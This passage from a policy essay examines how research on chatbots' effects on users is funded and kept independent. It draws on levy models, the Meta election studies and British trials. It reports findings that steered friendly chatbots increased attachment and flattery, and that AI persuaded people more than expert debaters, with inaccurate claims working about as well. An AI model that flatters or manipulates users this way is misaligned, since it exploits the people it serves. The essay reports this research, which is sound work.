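OpenTheBooks attributed at least $127 million of the total to Covid. Removing that leaves $140 million, or $35 million a year. This correction is crude because it also removes real research, such as a $2.4 million study at the University of Pennsylvania of the Covid misinformation that black and rural communities saw on social media. Meta could have matched $35 million with 0.08% of its 2024 research budget, which would pay for about a hundred researchers at $350,000 each. Meta quite possibly spends that much on studying its users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are therefore probably right that companies can outspend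 everyone else on this subject, but the "650 times" figure doesn't measure how much more they actually spend on it.

Money meant specifically for studying effects on users is much scarcer. In December 2022 Congress authorised $15 million a year, rising later to $25 million, for the National Institutes of Health to fund research on how technology and media, including AI, affect children. Congress has to provide the money separately. Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million, much of it for testing whether models could help people do dangerous things, and later offered up to £8.5 million in grants for research on AI's effects on society.

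| Source of the money | Purpose | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | All research and development | $57.4 billion |
| US government, 2021 to 2024 | Grants mentioning misinformation | $67 million |
| The same, without Covid | Grants mentioning misinformation | $35 million |
| National Institutes of Health | Technology and children | $15–25 million, if Congress provides it |
| OpenAI, December 2025 to November 2026 | Grants on mental health, teenagers and children | Up to $9 million |

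OpenAI's grants are small compared with what it could afford but large compared with public spending on the same questions. At the median rate that Matias and Epps gave for a public mental health grant, even $25 million a year would support only about 39 projects, covering everything from television to chatbots. Governments can also withdraw funding. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reported that the National Science Foundation began cancelling hundreds of grants after Donald Trump returned to office.

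### Whether donors could pay instead

Arrow concluded that research needs money from the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". A charitable foundation fits that description, can act faster than a government, and doesn't lose its budget when the president changes. For example, Templeton World Charities and the Knight Foundation supported a paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues about the dangers of company money, which a company probably wouldn't have paid for.

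However, donors choose subjects that interest them, and effects on users have not been the main interest of AI safety funders. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), which sets out what one large foundation wants to fund, lists more than thirty priority questions. Most are technical, such as how to keep control of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One is how extended interactions with real users shape a model's behavior, and when models become manipulative or approval-seeking. Another is how to preserve human agency. A computer scientist could answer much of the question about extended interactions by studying transcripts, without finding out whether the users had lost touch with their friends.

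A foundation can reasonably choose to fund work on keeping control of powerful AI instead of research on loneliness, since control may well matter more. But if several foundations make the same choice, research on loneliness goes unfunded. Donors can also free-ride, since each may hope that another will pay for the dull and expensive work of following a few thousand people for five years.

Some donors also have ties to the industry. Eric Schmidt, who founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, Wendy, used to run Google. A reader who worries about OpenAI's money therefore has some reason to ask about the Schmidts' as well. These ties don't make the foundation's research unreliable, and much of its agenda is about faults in AI systems.

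Foundations are best at paying for the first small studies of a problem, including ones that neither a company nor a government wants. They are less suited to being the sole funder of a long study, because a donor can lose interest halfway through and doesn't have to explain why.

### Tests that the companies owe

A taxpayer might reasonably ask why the public should pay to find out whether OpenAI's product is safe, when drug companies pay for trials of their own medicines. If the government did the testing, chatbot companies would save money and might take less care.

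Arrow described how fire insurance makes a building's owner less careful about fires. Insurers therefore often leave the owner to bear part of the loss. Public research on harm could work like free insurance for AI companies, which could release risky features and leave universities to discover the consequences. Blomquist and colleagues accept that AI safety needs broad cooperation but warn that this must not make the leading developers less accountable.

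Who pays for a study should depend on who can use its results. Before OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT voice, it should pay to find out whether the voice makes people dependent, since that question is about its own product. Public money should fund research that applies to all chatbots, such as whether people who confide in one for three years end up with fewer friends. No single company has a duty to answer that question, and the results would be useful to parents, doctors and lawmakers as well as to the company's rivals. Public money should also fund the development of a good questionnaire for measuring emotional dependence, which every later study could use.

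Bengio and colleagues list mental health and consumer protection among their priorities. Their list includes fast screening of new models for unknown risks, and trials of mental health effects during a gradual release, as with new medicines. Companies should pay for both. The list also includes better ways to measure flattery, which should be publicly funded because they would benefit everyone.

Some research benefits the public but is needed because of a company's product. If OpenAI tests its own voice feature and reports no problem, for example, someone else should occasionally repeat the test. A regulator could reasonably choose the researchers and charge OpenAI for the work.

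Preventing harm doesn't always require more research. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. A government should start making companies test for flattery before it spends $50 million on learning more about it.

### Public money that ends up with the companies

Another objection is that a public programme may enrich the companies it is meant to balance. The best-known example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American plan to give academics computing power and data for AI research. The government would have to rent most of the computers.

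The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, criticised the plan while officials were still designing it. Its *Democratize AI?* (2021), written with the research group Data & Society, argued that the computing would realistically have to come from the same large companies, so the plan would strengthen their control over the field while claiming to democratise it. Meredith Whittaker, the institute's cofounder, told FedScoop it would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, told Marketplace that the likely winners were Google, Amazon and Microsoft (*Who benefits from a national AI program*, 2024).

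Supporters replied that academics couldn't wait. An opinion article in The Hill proposed paying for commercial computing in the short term while the government built its own. Jen King of Stanford HAI, a university institute that promoted the plan, said it would support publicly focused projects while private companies led so much of the field. Renting is the only quick way to get the computers, but temporary arrangements like this tend to last, and a university that has built its work around Google's systems will find it hard to stop using them.

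The objection matters much less for research on users. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, but most of the cost of a loneliness study is pay for staff and participants. Some money could still go back to AI companies. Suppose a trial needs 3,100 people to detect a small effect, and half of them use a chatbot. If the researchers bought each of those 1,550 people a $20-a-month subscription for a year, the chatbot's developer would receive $372,000, which is more than the $310,000 that all the participants would receive at $100 each.

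Researchers could avoid paying for most accounts by using free versions or recruiting people who already subscribe. They could also ask the developer to supply the accounts, as drug companies sometimes supply the medicine for a publicly funded trial, but they would then depend on the developer's goodwill.

### Who is asking for public money

The Singapore Consensus is the broadest recent call for faster growth in both public and private investment in safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which is evidence that people inside the companies don't think their employers spend enough on it. But the paper covers everything from biological weapons to runaway AI, and it doesn't specify amounts or what share of the work governments should pay for.

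Bak-Coleman and colleagues want governments to make research on the effects of technology a funding priority. They also suggest an international panel, modelled on the one for climate change, to summarise the evidence and press companies for data. In 2025, Harvard's GETTING-Plurality Research Network asked the National Science Foundation to invest in evaluating AI systems' real-world consequences as well as their technical performance. The network listed user safety and mental health among the areas where public research could help, although its first request was for public computing.

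Most of these people are researchers, who would receive the money. They criticize this kind of conflict of interest in others, and it should make readers wary of claims that there is never enough funding, though it doesn't make those claims wrong. The Singapore contributors include company staff, which adds some credibility because their employers could end up paying, through taxes or a levy, for research that hurts sales.

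### Taking the industry's money without giving it control

Arrow suggested in 1962 that industry, government and philanthropy might jointly finance research institutes. Several arrangements since then have used an industry's money, or a fixed share of a public budget, under rules meant to stop the people with the most at stake from influencing the results.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the research | Who publishes |
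|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, about half each | The institute's research committee | The institute, with its reviewers' comments |
| British gambling levy | Gambling companies, by law | Mainly UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body | The researchers |
| Human Genome Project set-aside | US taxpayers | The agencies running the project, with outside reviewers | The researchers |
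| Fairness in AI programme | National Science Foundation and Amazon, about half each | The National Science Foundation, with outside reviewers | The researchers |

#### Car fumes

The Health Effects Institute opened in 1980 to study what vehicle emissions do to people. The carmakers and the government's environmental regulator distrusted each other's science, so they agreed to pay for a body that neither would run. One committee of scientists chooses the studies. A separate committee reviews the finished work, and the institute publishes it with that committee's comments whatever the result. The institute also doesn't recommend policies, which helps it keep the trust of both sponsors.

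The Health Effects Institute was most useful in a dispute over a 1993 Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths in six American cities. Industry groups wanted to see the data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. The institute chose a new team, Harvard gave it access to the records, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. A similar body could check a chatbot company's analysis of private conversations without making the conversations public.

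Independence from its sponsors has not kept the institute's research free of errors. In 2002 researchers discovered that a setting in standard statistical software had inflated the results of a large study the institute had funded on air pollution and daily deaths in 90 American cities. Correcting the error cut the estimated effect of pollution by between a third and a half. But its independence gave the institute less reason to hide the error, and it published the new analyses the following year.

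The weakness of this funding is that either sponsor could do great damage by leaving, so the institute can't go long without the confidence of both. But the institute has an advantage that one studying chatbots would lack, because scientists can measure the fumes from a car without the maker's help.

#### Gambling

For years, Britain relied on gambling companies to donate money for research, prevention and treatment. The companies decided how much to give, and some gave token amounts. Most of the money went through a charity, GambleAware. Many researchers wouldn't accept it. In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped taking the charity's money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable about where it came from.

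A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from gamblers after paying out winnings, depending on the type of gambling. The government expected this to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. A company that dislikes a study can't reduce its payments in response, and the companies have no part in choosing the researchers.

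The change left charities that had relied on GambleAware's grants facing an uncertain wait for the new money, and GambleAware decided to close. The levy also ties the research budget to the industry's income, so a measure that reduced gambling would leave less money to study it. Some researchers may still regard the money as tainted, though it is hard to see why a levy compromises them more than a salary paid partly from tobacco taxes.

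#### Genes

The Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget for research on its own ethical, legal and social consequences. James Watson, its first director at the National Institutes of Health, promised 3%, and the share later rose to 5%. This is the simplest of the four designs because it needs no new tax or agreement with an industry. Funding for research on the consequences also grows automatically with funding for the science.

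The arrangement was flawed because the officials running the project were also paying its critics. They set up a working group of outside experts to advise on policy, but the group had little power. Its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 in a dispute over its independence, and the agencies later disbanded it. The grants produced a large academic literature, though critics complained that lawmakers made little use of it.

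Any government that wants to promote AI would face the same conflict. It could reduce the conflict by giving the set-aside to a health agency instead of the agency that pays for AI development. It would also have to decide what the percentage applies to. Three percent of Meta's research and development costs in 2025 would be $1.7 billion, far more than researchers on this subject could sensibly spend.

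#### Fairness in AI

In 2019 the National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to spend up to $10 million each over three years on research into fairness in AI. The foundation's reviewers picked the winners and Amazon had no vote, which prevented the most obvious form of company control. The programme supported work that academics wanted to do.

Amazon had still helped to choose the subject. At the time, academics were criticising the company for selling face recognition software that made more mistakes on women with darker skin. Research on making such software fairer was useful, but it rested on the assumption that companies would keep selling it. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected that Amazon could steer the work towards its own goals. A programme on "healthy AI companionship" half funded by a companion app would raise the same difficulty, because it would leave little room to conclude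 that children shouldn't have AI companions at all.

Amazon's funding was also voluntary. A company that joins a programme for three years can decline to renew, and researchers who hope for another round of funding know this.

#### What a levy on chatbots might raise

The gambling levy solves more of the problem than the other three models because companies can't choose what is studied or withdraw. Even a low rate would raise a lot of money. At 0.1% of revenue, the lowest rate gambling companies pay, Meta alone would have owed $201 million for 2025. If a fifth of that went to research, the same share as in Britain, researchers would get $40 million, more than the US government spent in a typical recent year on misinformation grants unrelated to Covid.

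Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising on social media, so a levy on chatbots alone would raise much less from the company. Lawmakers would have to decide how to treat a chatbot that comes free inside a search engine or an office program, and whether to charge developers who give their models away. They could exempt small companies, as long as the exemption didn't cover companion apps, some of which are small and may do more harm per user than ChatGPT.

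In the invented example, a levy of $2 million on each of the five companies would also let a public body pay for the $10 million study, even if all five would rather nobody did it.

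## What publicly funded studies have found and what limits them

A few governments already fund research on chatbot users without a levy. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has worked with university researchers on some of the largest experiments so far, covering emotional attachment, personal advice and persuasion.

### A chatbot that tries to make friends

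*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants to be friends. The study recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They resembled the population in age, gender and race. About 90% finished, compared with 39% in the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT.

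The researchers set the chatbot's friendliness from inside the model. As a language model reads a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and alters them layer by layer. Kirk and colleagues trained an extra list, called a steering vector, that pushes those numbers towards friendlier answers. At one layer they changed the model's numbers *h* to

h + λv,

where *v* is the steering vector and λ is its strength. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, professed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Each participant got one of five settings between the two.

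Instructing the chatbot to be friendly would have been easier, but users can persuade a chatbot to stop following an instruction. In simulated conversations, asking for a different style shifted models that relied on instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale but barely affected a strongly steered model.

At first, people rated the friendlier versions (those with λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But the difference in attachment grew over the month. When asked each week whether they felt sad that their conversations were over, people with the friendlier versions scored 6 points higher on average. They also said they were more likely to seek an AI companion in future. Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, because the friendliest version put some people off.

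The friendlier versions made no measurable difference to emotional health, or to a combined measure of loneliness and social contact. The margin of error was about 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI. This is good evidence that using a friendly chatbot rather than a cold one for a few minutes a day doesn't harm the average adult within a month. The trial can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

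The most alarming result needs careful interpretation. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants enjoyed the chatbot less over the month but became sadder at the thought of stopping, which the researchers regard as a signal of dependency. The friendlier versions raised this share by about 4 percentage points compared with the colder ones, or one extra person for every 23 who used them. The gap was 9 points between friendly chatbots that discussed personal matters and cold ones that discussed politics.

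However, someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count towards the 23%. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Probably few of the 23% were dependent in any medical sense.

The trial also can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery. On a standard test of flattery, the model's score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. If people became attached because the chatbot kept agreeing with them, a developer could keep the jokes and remove the flattery. Testing this would require another trial that varies the two separately.

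The paper names no funder, but five of its seven authors worked at the Institute, so taxpayers presumably paid for much of it. Two of the five also held posts at Oxford. The other two authors did too, and one of them also worked for Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert workers.

### Advice and persuasion

People may act on what a chatbot tells them even if they feel no attachment to it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 British people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.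 The advice didn't improve their wellbeing.

These figures are based on people's own reports, and someone may say they followed advice to get more sleep when they didn't. The 60% figure is more worrying than the 75% because bad advice about a serious problem can do more damage. Nine of the ten authors worked at the Institute, and two had ties to a company called Limbic AI.

The largest of the three projects tested whether AI could change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, supported by the Institute and run with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved their opinions by about 14 points out of 100, compared with 8 for elite debaters, some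 of them world champions. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so most of the findings concern deliberate influence rather than unintended effects. But participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well. A chatbot that makes unintentional errors in everyday use could therefore mislead people as effectively as one set up to deceive them.

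In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. A study that ended on the day of the conversation would have overstated the lasting change in opinion about sevenfold. Short trials of social media can understate harm, whereas a short trial here would have overstated it. Longer studies are therefore useful because they are more accurate, whichever side the results favour.

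### What the companies could have done themselves

Companies also run such trials and publish them. OpenAI and MIT ran one that varied how engaging ChatGPT's voice was. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Google DeepMind ran in-house. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, information about them from a survey, or neither. Personalisation affected how people shared information and sought advice, but their sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on how long they had been using it.

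The DeepMind researchers registered their plan in advance, as a careful university team would. But they designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations. With about 330 people in each group, a simple comparison would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial that lasted four times as many weeks. They also released their code and data, so outsiders can check their work more thoroughly.

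A public body is also better placed to compare companies. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from many developers and found that friendliness had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as the study's own model at λ = 0.28, not far below the setting that caused the most attachment. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If OpenAI had published either comparison, readers would have wondered whether it had chosen a test that suited ChatGPT.

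The public researchers lacked records of ordinary use. They paid people to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes, so they couldn't learn who would choose to talk to it for six hours. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants gave up some of their time to say goodbye to the chatbot, but the researchers couldn't see whether any of them then downloaded a companion app. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Navigating the uncharted* that reliable data is lacking on how people use advanced AI and to what effect.

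### Where public money is going now

The largest new American programme close to this subject is ARIA, a research institute on AI assistants at Brown University that held its launch event in November 2025. The National Science Foundation is giving it $20 million over five years, according to Brown University (2025). That is $4 million a year, about what six typical public mental health grants cost. ARIA also aims to make better assistants, especially for mental health, so only part of the money will go to studying how existing chatbots affect people.

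Britain's grants are similarly broad. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported the launch of the government's grant programme in May 2024. The first 20 projects received up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Many concern subjects such as infrastructure and financial markets. The Institute has also funded a project on companion apps at Trinity College Dublin, which will examine deceptive design and how conversations foster emotional dependency, according to ADAPT's *AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin Secures Major UK Grant*.

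Canada set up an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, but the money is for AI safety in general. The European Union supports research mainly through Horizon Europe, a programme worth more than €90 billion from 2021 to 2027, in which a proposal to study lonely chatbot users competes with proposals in unrelated fields such as batteries and cancer. Neither total measures what governments spend on research into how AI affects its users.

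Campaigners and lawmakers have put much of their effort into rules for chatbots rather than research on them. In January 2026, Fairplay and more than 70 other organisations released a model chatbot bill to protect users. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires companies to report each year from July 2027 how often they refer users to crisis services. Researchers may find these reports useful, but they won't be able to tell from a count of referrals whether anyone got help.

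Health bodies have been more direct about the lack of research. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 that recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. The organisation's head of AI, Sameer Pujari, said adoption had "far outstripped investment in understanding its impact on mental health". In July, 20 researchers wrote in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that work on AI in mental health was fragmented and its standards inconsistent, which more money won't fix if every team measures dependence differently.

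### Products that change faster than studies

Even a well-funded study may describe a version of a chatbot that no longer exists. Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias made this argument in *Science* in 2025. According to the university, technology companies change their products daily or weekly, and research can be out of date before it is finished.

The models tested in the British trials were no longer new when the results were published. Kirk and colleagues finished their trial in June 2025 and released the paper in December, which is quick for academics, but their model dated from the previous year. Luettgau and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's main model by the time they published.

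Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to universities and charities, which have a fraction of the resources and can't get the data they need, so good evidence arrives late or not at all. Governments hesitate to regulate without that evidence, and companies then have little reason to spend more. Orben and Matias also say that some companies have allegedly refused to invest substantially in safety research without conclusive evidence of cause and effect, while declining to fund the research that would produce it.

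The complaint applies less to AI companies than to social media companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published studies of effects on users, but it is still fair about resources.

Orben and Matias propose a public registry where people report harm from technology, as drivers and police report car crashes. It could have picked up cases like that of Jim, whose doctors took months to connect his psychosis with his chatbot. They would also add information about AI to existing records, such as death records. If coroners had to note whether someone had been confiding in a chatbot, they would produce evidence that neither OpenAI nor hospitals have now.

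Registries are much better at revealing new kinds of harm than at measuring how common they are. Five hundred reports of psychosis might mean there were 500 cases or 50,000, and reports would rise after news coverage. A registry also couldn't show how many of the people reported would have become ill without using AI.

The other main proposal is "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test remedies. For example, if early surveys suggested that people become dependent on chatbots that claim to miss them, academics might normally spend three years establishing that the claim causes the dependence before looking for a remedy. Under the proposal, a panel of experts or members of the public could decide that the surveys justify testing a chatbot that never says it misses its users. If its users became less dependent, the test would have produced both a remedy and good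 evidence of the cause.

The panel would require less evidence when a company obstructed outside research and kept its own safety testing secret. This rule is clever because companies could no longer delay action by withholding data. They might respond by handing over large amounts of useless data, so the panel would need members who could recognise it. The lower standard is easier to defend for testing a remedy than for a permanent ban, since a mistaken test would do little harm and could be stopped.

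Researchers can also partly make up for the slowness of trials by studying features that many products share. The trial by Kirk and colleagues tested friendliness rather than a particular version of ChatGPT. When a developer releases a new model, anyone can score it on the same scale that day and roughly predict how attached people will become, without waiting for a new trial. The prediction could be wrong, because people may react differently to a more capable model that is equally friendly.

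### Who has to ask an ethics committee

Universities are slower than companies partly because they have to get ethics approval for research on people. In the United States, federal rules generally require an ethics board to review such research when the government pays for it, and many universities apply similar rules to all their studies. The federal rules mostly don't cover a company that experiments on its own users with its own money.

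In the best-known example, Facebook showed some of 689,003 users fewer happy or fewer sad posts for a week in January 2012, to find out whether their own posts would change. It relied on its terms of use instead of asking for their consent. The journal that published the results in 2014 later expressed concern, but accepted that a private company didn't have to follow the federal rules. Similarly, OpenAI could A/B test its flattering GPT-4o update without the approval a university would have needed to try the same thing on a few hundred students.

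Companies sometimes seek ethics review. An internal ethics board approved Google DeepMind's trial. Kirk and colleagues needed approval from both the Institute and a committee at Oxford, as did Hackenburg and colleagues. An internal board may be just as conscientious, but its members work within a company that has an interest in the result, and no law requires the company to consult them about product updates.

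Ethics review may be a smaller obstacle than lack of time, money and access to participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, interviewed 17 of them, and found that these shortages affected them most. Many also described tensions with their mentors, institutions or sectors. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than other researchers did, which matters because technical experts often judge applications for AI funding. Most of the sample worked at universities, and the interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably keener than average on this kind of research.

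Besides causing delay, the rules affect which chatbots researchers test. In a pilot, DeepMind's team noticed the model making conversations more emotional and rewrote the model's instructions to prevent this. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to stop a conversation and report harm. Both decisions were right, but a trial with such safeguards may find less harm than people encounter in ordinary use.

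The British trials also recruited only adults, although much of the public concern is about children. No ethics committee should let researchers try to make a 13-year-old dependent on a chatbot, so lawmakers who insist on proof from that kind of trial will not get it. Scientists will have to rely on surveys of children, or on trials that take a product away or make it safer, such as a month without a companion app.

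Extending university rules to every A/B test would be impractical because companies run so many. A narrower rule could require outside review when a company varies something to study its users' mental health. But like a register of studies, this rule would give companies a reason not to measure effects on mental health.

### When the government is the funder

Researchers who take public money to avoid a company's influence depend on politicians instead. When the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants in April 2025, it said it would no longer fund research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to restrict Americans' free speech. A researcher who wants to study how chatbots spread false medical claims might now leave the word "misinformation" out of the proposal, or choose another subject.

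The wider budget is uncertain too. The Association for Psychological Science's *From Crisis to Opportunity* reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting all research funding by 22% in the 2026 fiscal year. Congress sets the budget, so the proposal doesn't guarantee a cut, but the threat of one makes a five-year study harder to plan. Foundations offered emergency grants to education researchers who had lost federal funding, but not enough to replace it.

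The British government also changed its priorities in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as crime and threats to national security. The change didn't end research on attachment, since the trial by Kirk and colleagues began two months later, but a future minister could decide that loneliness has little to do with security.

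The way a government chooses projects affects how easily it can interfere. For the 20 British grants, more than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications and an expert panel assessed them, but the UK AI Security Institute made the final selection. That is reasonable for an agency with a particular job, but it also lets officials drop an awkward project that the reviewers liked. This would be harder if the panel's ranking were binding.

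Governments that pay for this research also want their AI industries to succeed. The National Science Foundation announced a combined $100 million for ARIA and four similar institutes, in partnership with Capital One and Intel. According to the University of New Mexico (2025), the foundation linked the institutes to a White House plan for American leadership in AI, and the foundation's acting head spoke of "boosting U.S. competitiveness". An institute with that mission can easily report that AI assistants need better safeguards, but would find it more awkward to conclude that many people should use them less.

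Nothing suggests that this has affected the British trials, which include many results that a government keen on AI might have preferred not to publish. Outsiders can also partly check for themselves, because Kirk and colleagues publicly registered their plans. These included tests of whether the chatbot could influence people's moral views, their gifts to charity and their willingness to stay in the study. The paper says those results will appear separately, so outsiders can ask about them if they are never published.

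Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code but only 24 example transcripts, because Institute policy forbids sharing the rest. There are good reasons for this, since the transcripts often contain personal details and developers could use them to train more persuasive models. But it means that nobody outside can read the remaining conversations and check how the researchers' software judged which claims were true. An independent team could do this on the Institute's premises without taking a copy.

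Having several public funders reduces the political risk. Different governments rarely turn against the same subject in the same year, and Britain's grant to a university in Dublin shows that a government can fund research abroad. An American team that loses its grant can't count on getting a British one, but a long study with two public sponsors would be harder for either sponsor to stop.

### The Coalition's meeting in Chapel Hill

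Campaigners and academics have begun to organise the field themselves. The coalition that Fairplay joined in February 2026 has since dropped "Harms" from its name and become the AI Psychological Research Coalition. It held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on October 19 and 20, 2026 (AI Psychological Research Coalition, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026). Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups took part (Chatterjee, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, 2026). The organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities.

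The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one American state. More than half used chatbots, and in a typical classroom two to four children said they would prefer an AI to a person their own age. The survey can't establish whether chatbots caused the preference, but it would be a useful starting point for following the same children over several years.

According to SmarterArticles, the participants wanted urgent research on seven subjects: mental illness, thinking and learning, relationships, emotions and identity, dependency, knowledge and information, and child development. They also agreed to build shared research infrastructure, keep a review of the evidence up to date and work with legal and policy groups on safety tests. The shared infrastructure may be the most valuable, since small teams could pool study participants and use the same questionnaires.

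The Coalition is a non-profit, not a public funder. Zak Stein, a psychologist, founded it with Fairplay and other backers, but Fairplay didn't say in its launch announcement how much any of them gave. The Coalition plans to help research teams find funding and to give them public relations support. Staff of the National Institutes of Health attended the conference, so the Coalition's priorities could influence how the government spends its research budget.

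Several participants had already made up their minds. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that helped put on the event, said that "we are in a public health emergency". The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families suing technology companies, also sent people. The Coalition describes its review of the evidence as an effort to "bridge research and advocacy". All this strengthens the doubt about whether the Coalition would publish reassuring results, though it doesn't make its research wrong.

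The Coalition has also been collecting accounts from adults whose behavior, mood or relationships changed after long use of a chatbot. This is a small version of the registry that Orben and Matias want, and it has the same weakness, because people who used a chatbot for a year and noticed no change have no reason to write in. To find out how common these changes are, the Coalition's researchers would have to follow a representative group of users, register the study beforehand and commit to publishing it even if most users turned out to be fine.

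## What it means for research to be independent of a developer

A professor with a government grant doesn't need OpenAI's money but may still need its data, its permission to publish, or a job there one day. People who call research independent often mean only that it is free of one of these needs. Meta paid for a group of studies on social media and its staff handled the data, but in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), it described the academics it had worked with as having "full operational and intellectual independence" and pointed out that it hadn't paid them.

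Six separate questions make independence easier to judge:

1. Who pays for the study?
2. Who chooses what it asks?
3. Who supplies the data or the model, and can they change it during the study?
4. Who does the analysis?
5. Who can delay, redact or block publication?
6. Whose career depends on the company?

A study can be independent in some of these ways but not in others. OpenAI helped pay for the trial by Zhao and colleagues but did not control it. The company could still have updated ChatGPT partway through without telling the researchers. If a government-funded team analyzed records that OpenAI had selected, its funding would be independent but its data would be open to doubt.

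A company's ability to alter data may threaten independence more than its funding does, although funding gets the most attention. A researcher who takes a company's grant can still report unfavorable findings if they have a written right to publish. That right may not help if the company has altered the data, because the researcher may not know there is anything unfavorable to report.

### The 2020 election studies

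The best test of these questions comes from social media. In early 2020, Meta and a group of academics agreed to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American presidential election. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the founders of Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and universities, recommended professors Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to Meta. Stroud and Tucker then chose the rest of the academic team.

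The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin. Wagner attended about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read the team's emails and drafts. He discussed the results with the editor of Tech Policy Press, a news site, in Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

The academics protected their independence well in some respects. They took no pay from Meta, had the final say over the analysis and the wording of the papers, and registered their plans before they had any data. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first papers until a few weeks before publication. Meta could refuse something that broke the law or endangered users' privacy, but it couldn't block a result for being unfavorable.

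The academics used these rights. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, before the first four papers came out in July 2023, but it waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. When the statement appeared, both Wagner and the journal *Science* thought it went further than the evidence. Clegg had written that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization, but Wagner observed that hardly anyone had claimed they did.

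Meta kept control of the data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees to handle the raw records. The academics on this project refused because they wanted no financial tie to Meta, so they had to depend on Meta's staff to run the analyses. They checked the code and sometimes watched the work on a shared screen.

Meta also limited what the academics could test. They could compare Facebook's normal feed with a simpler one, or with no Facebook at all, but they couldn't design new features that might reduce polarization. This is a serious limit, because it let them study whether Facebook was harmful but not whether a better Facebook was possible. A chatbot company could impose the same limit by letting outsiders compare ChatGPT with no ChatGPT, but not with a version that flatters people less.

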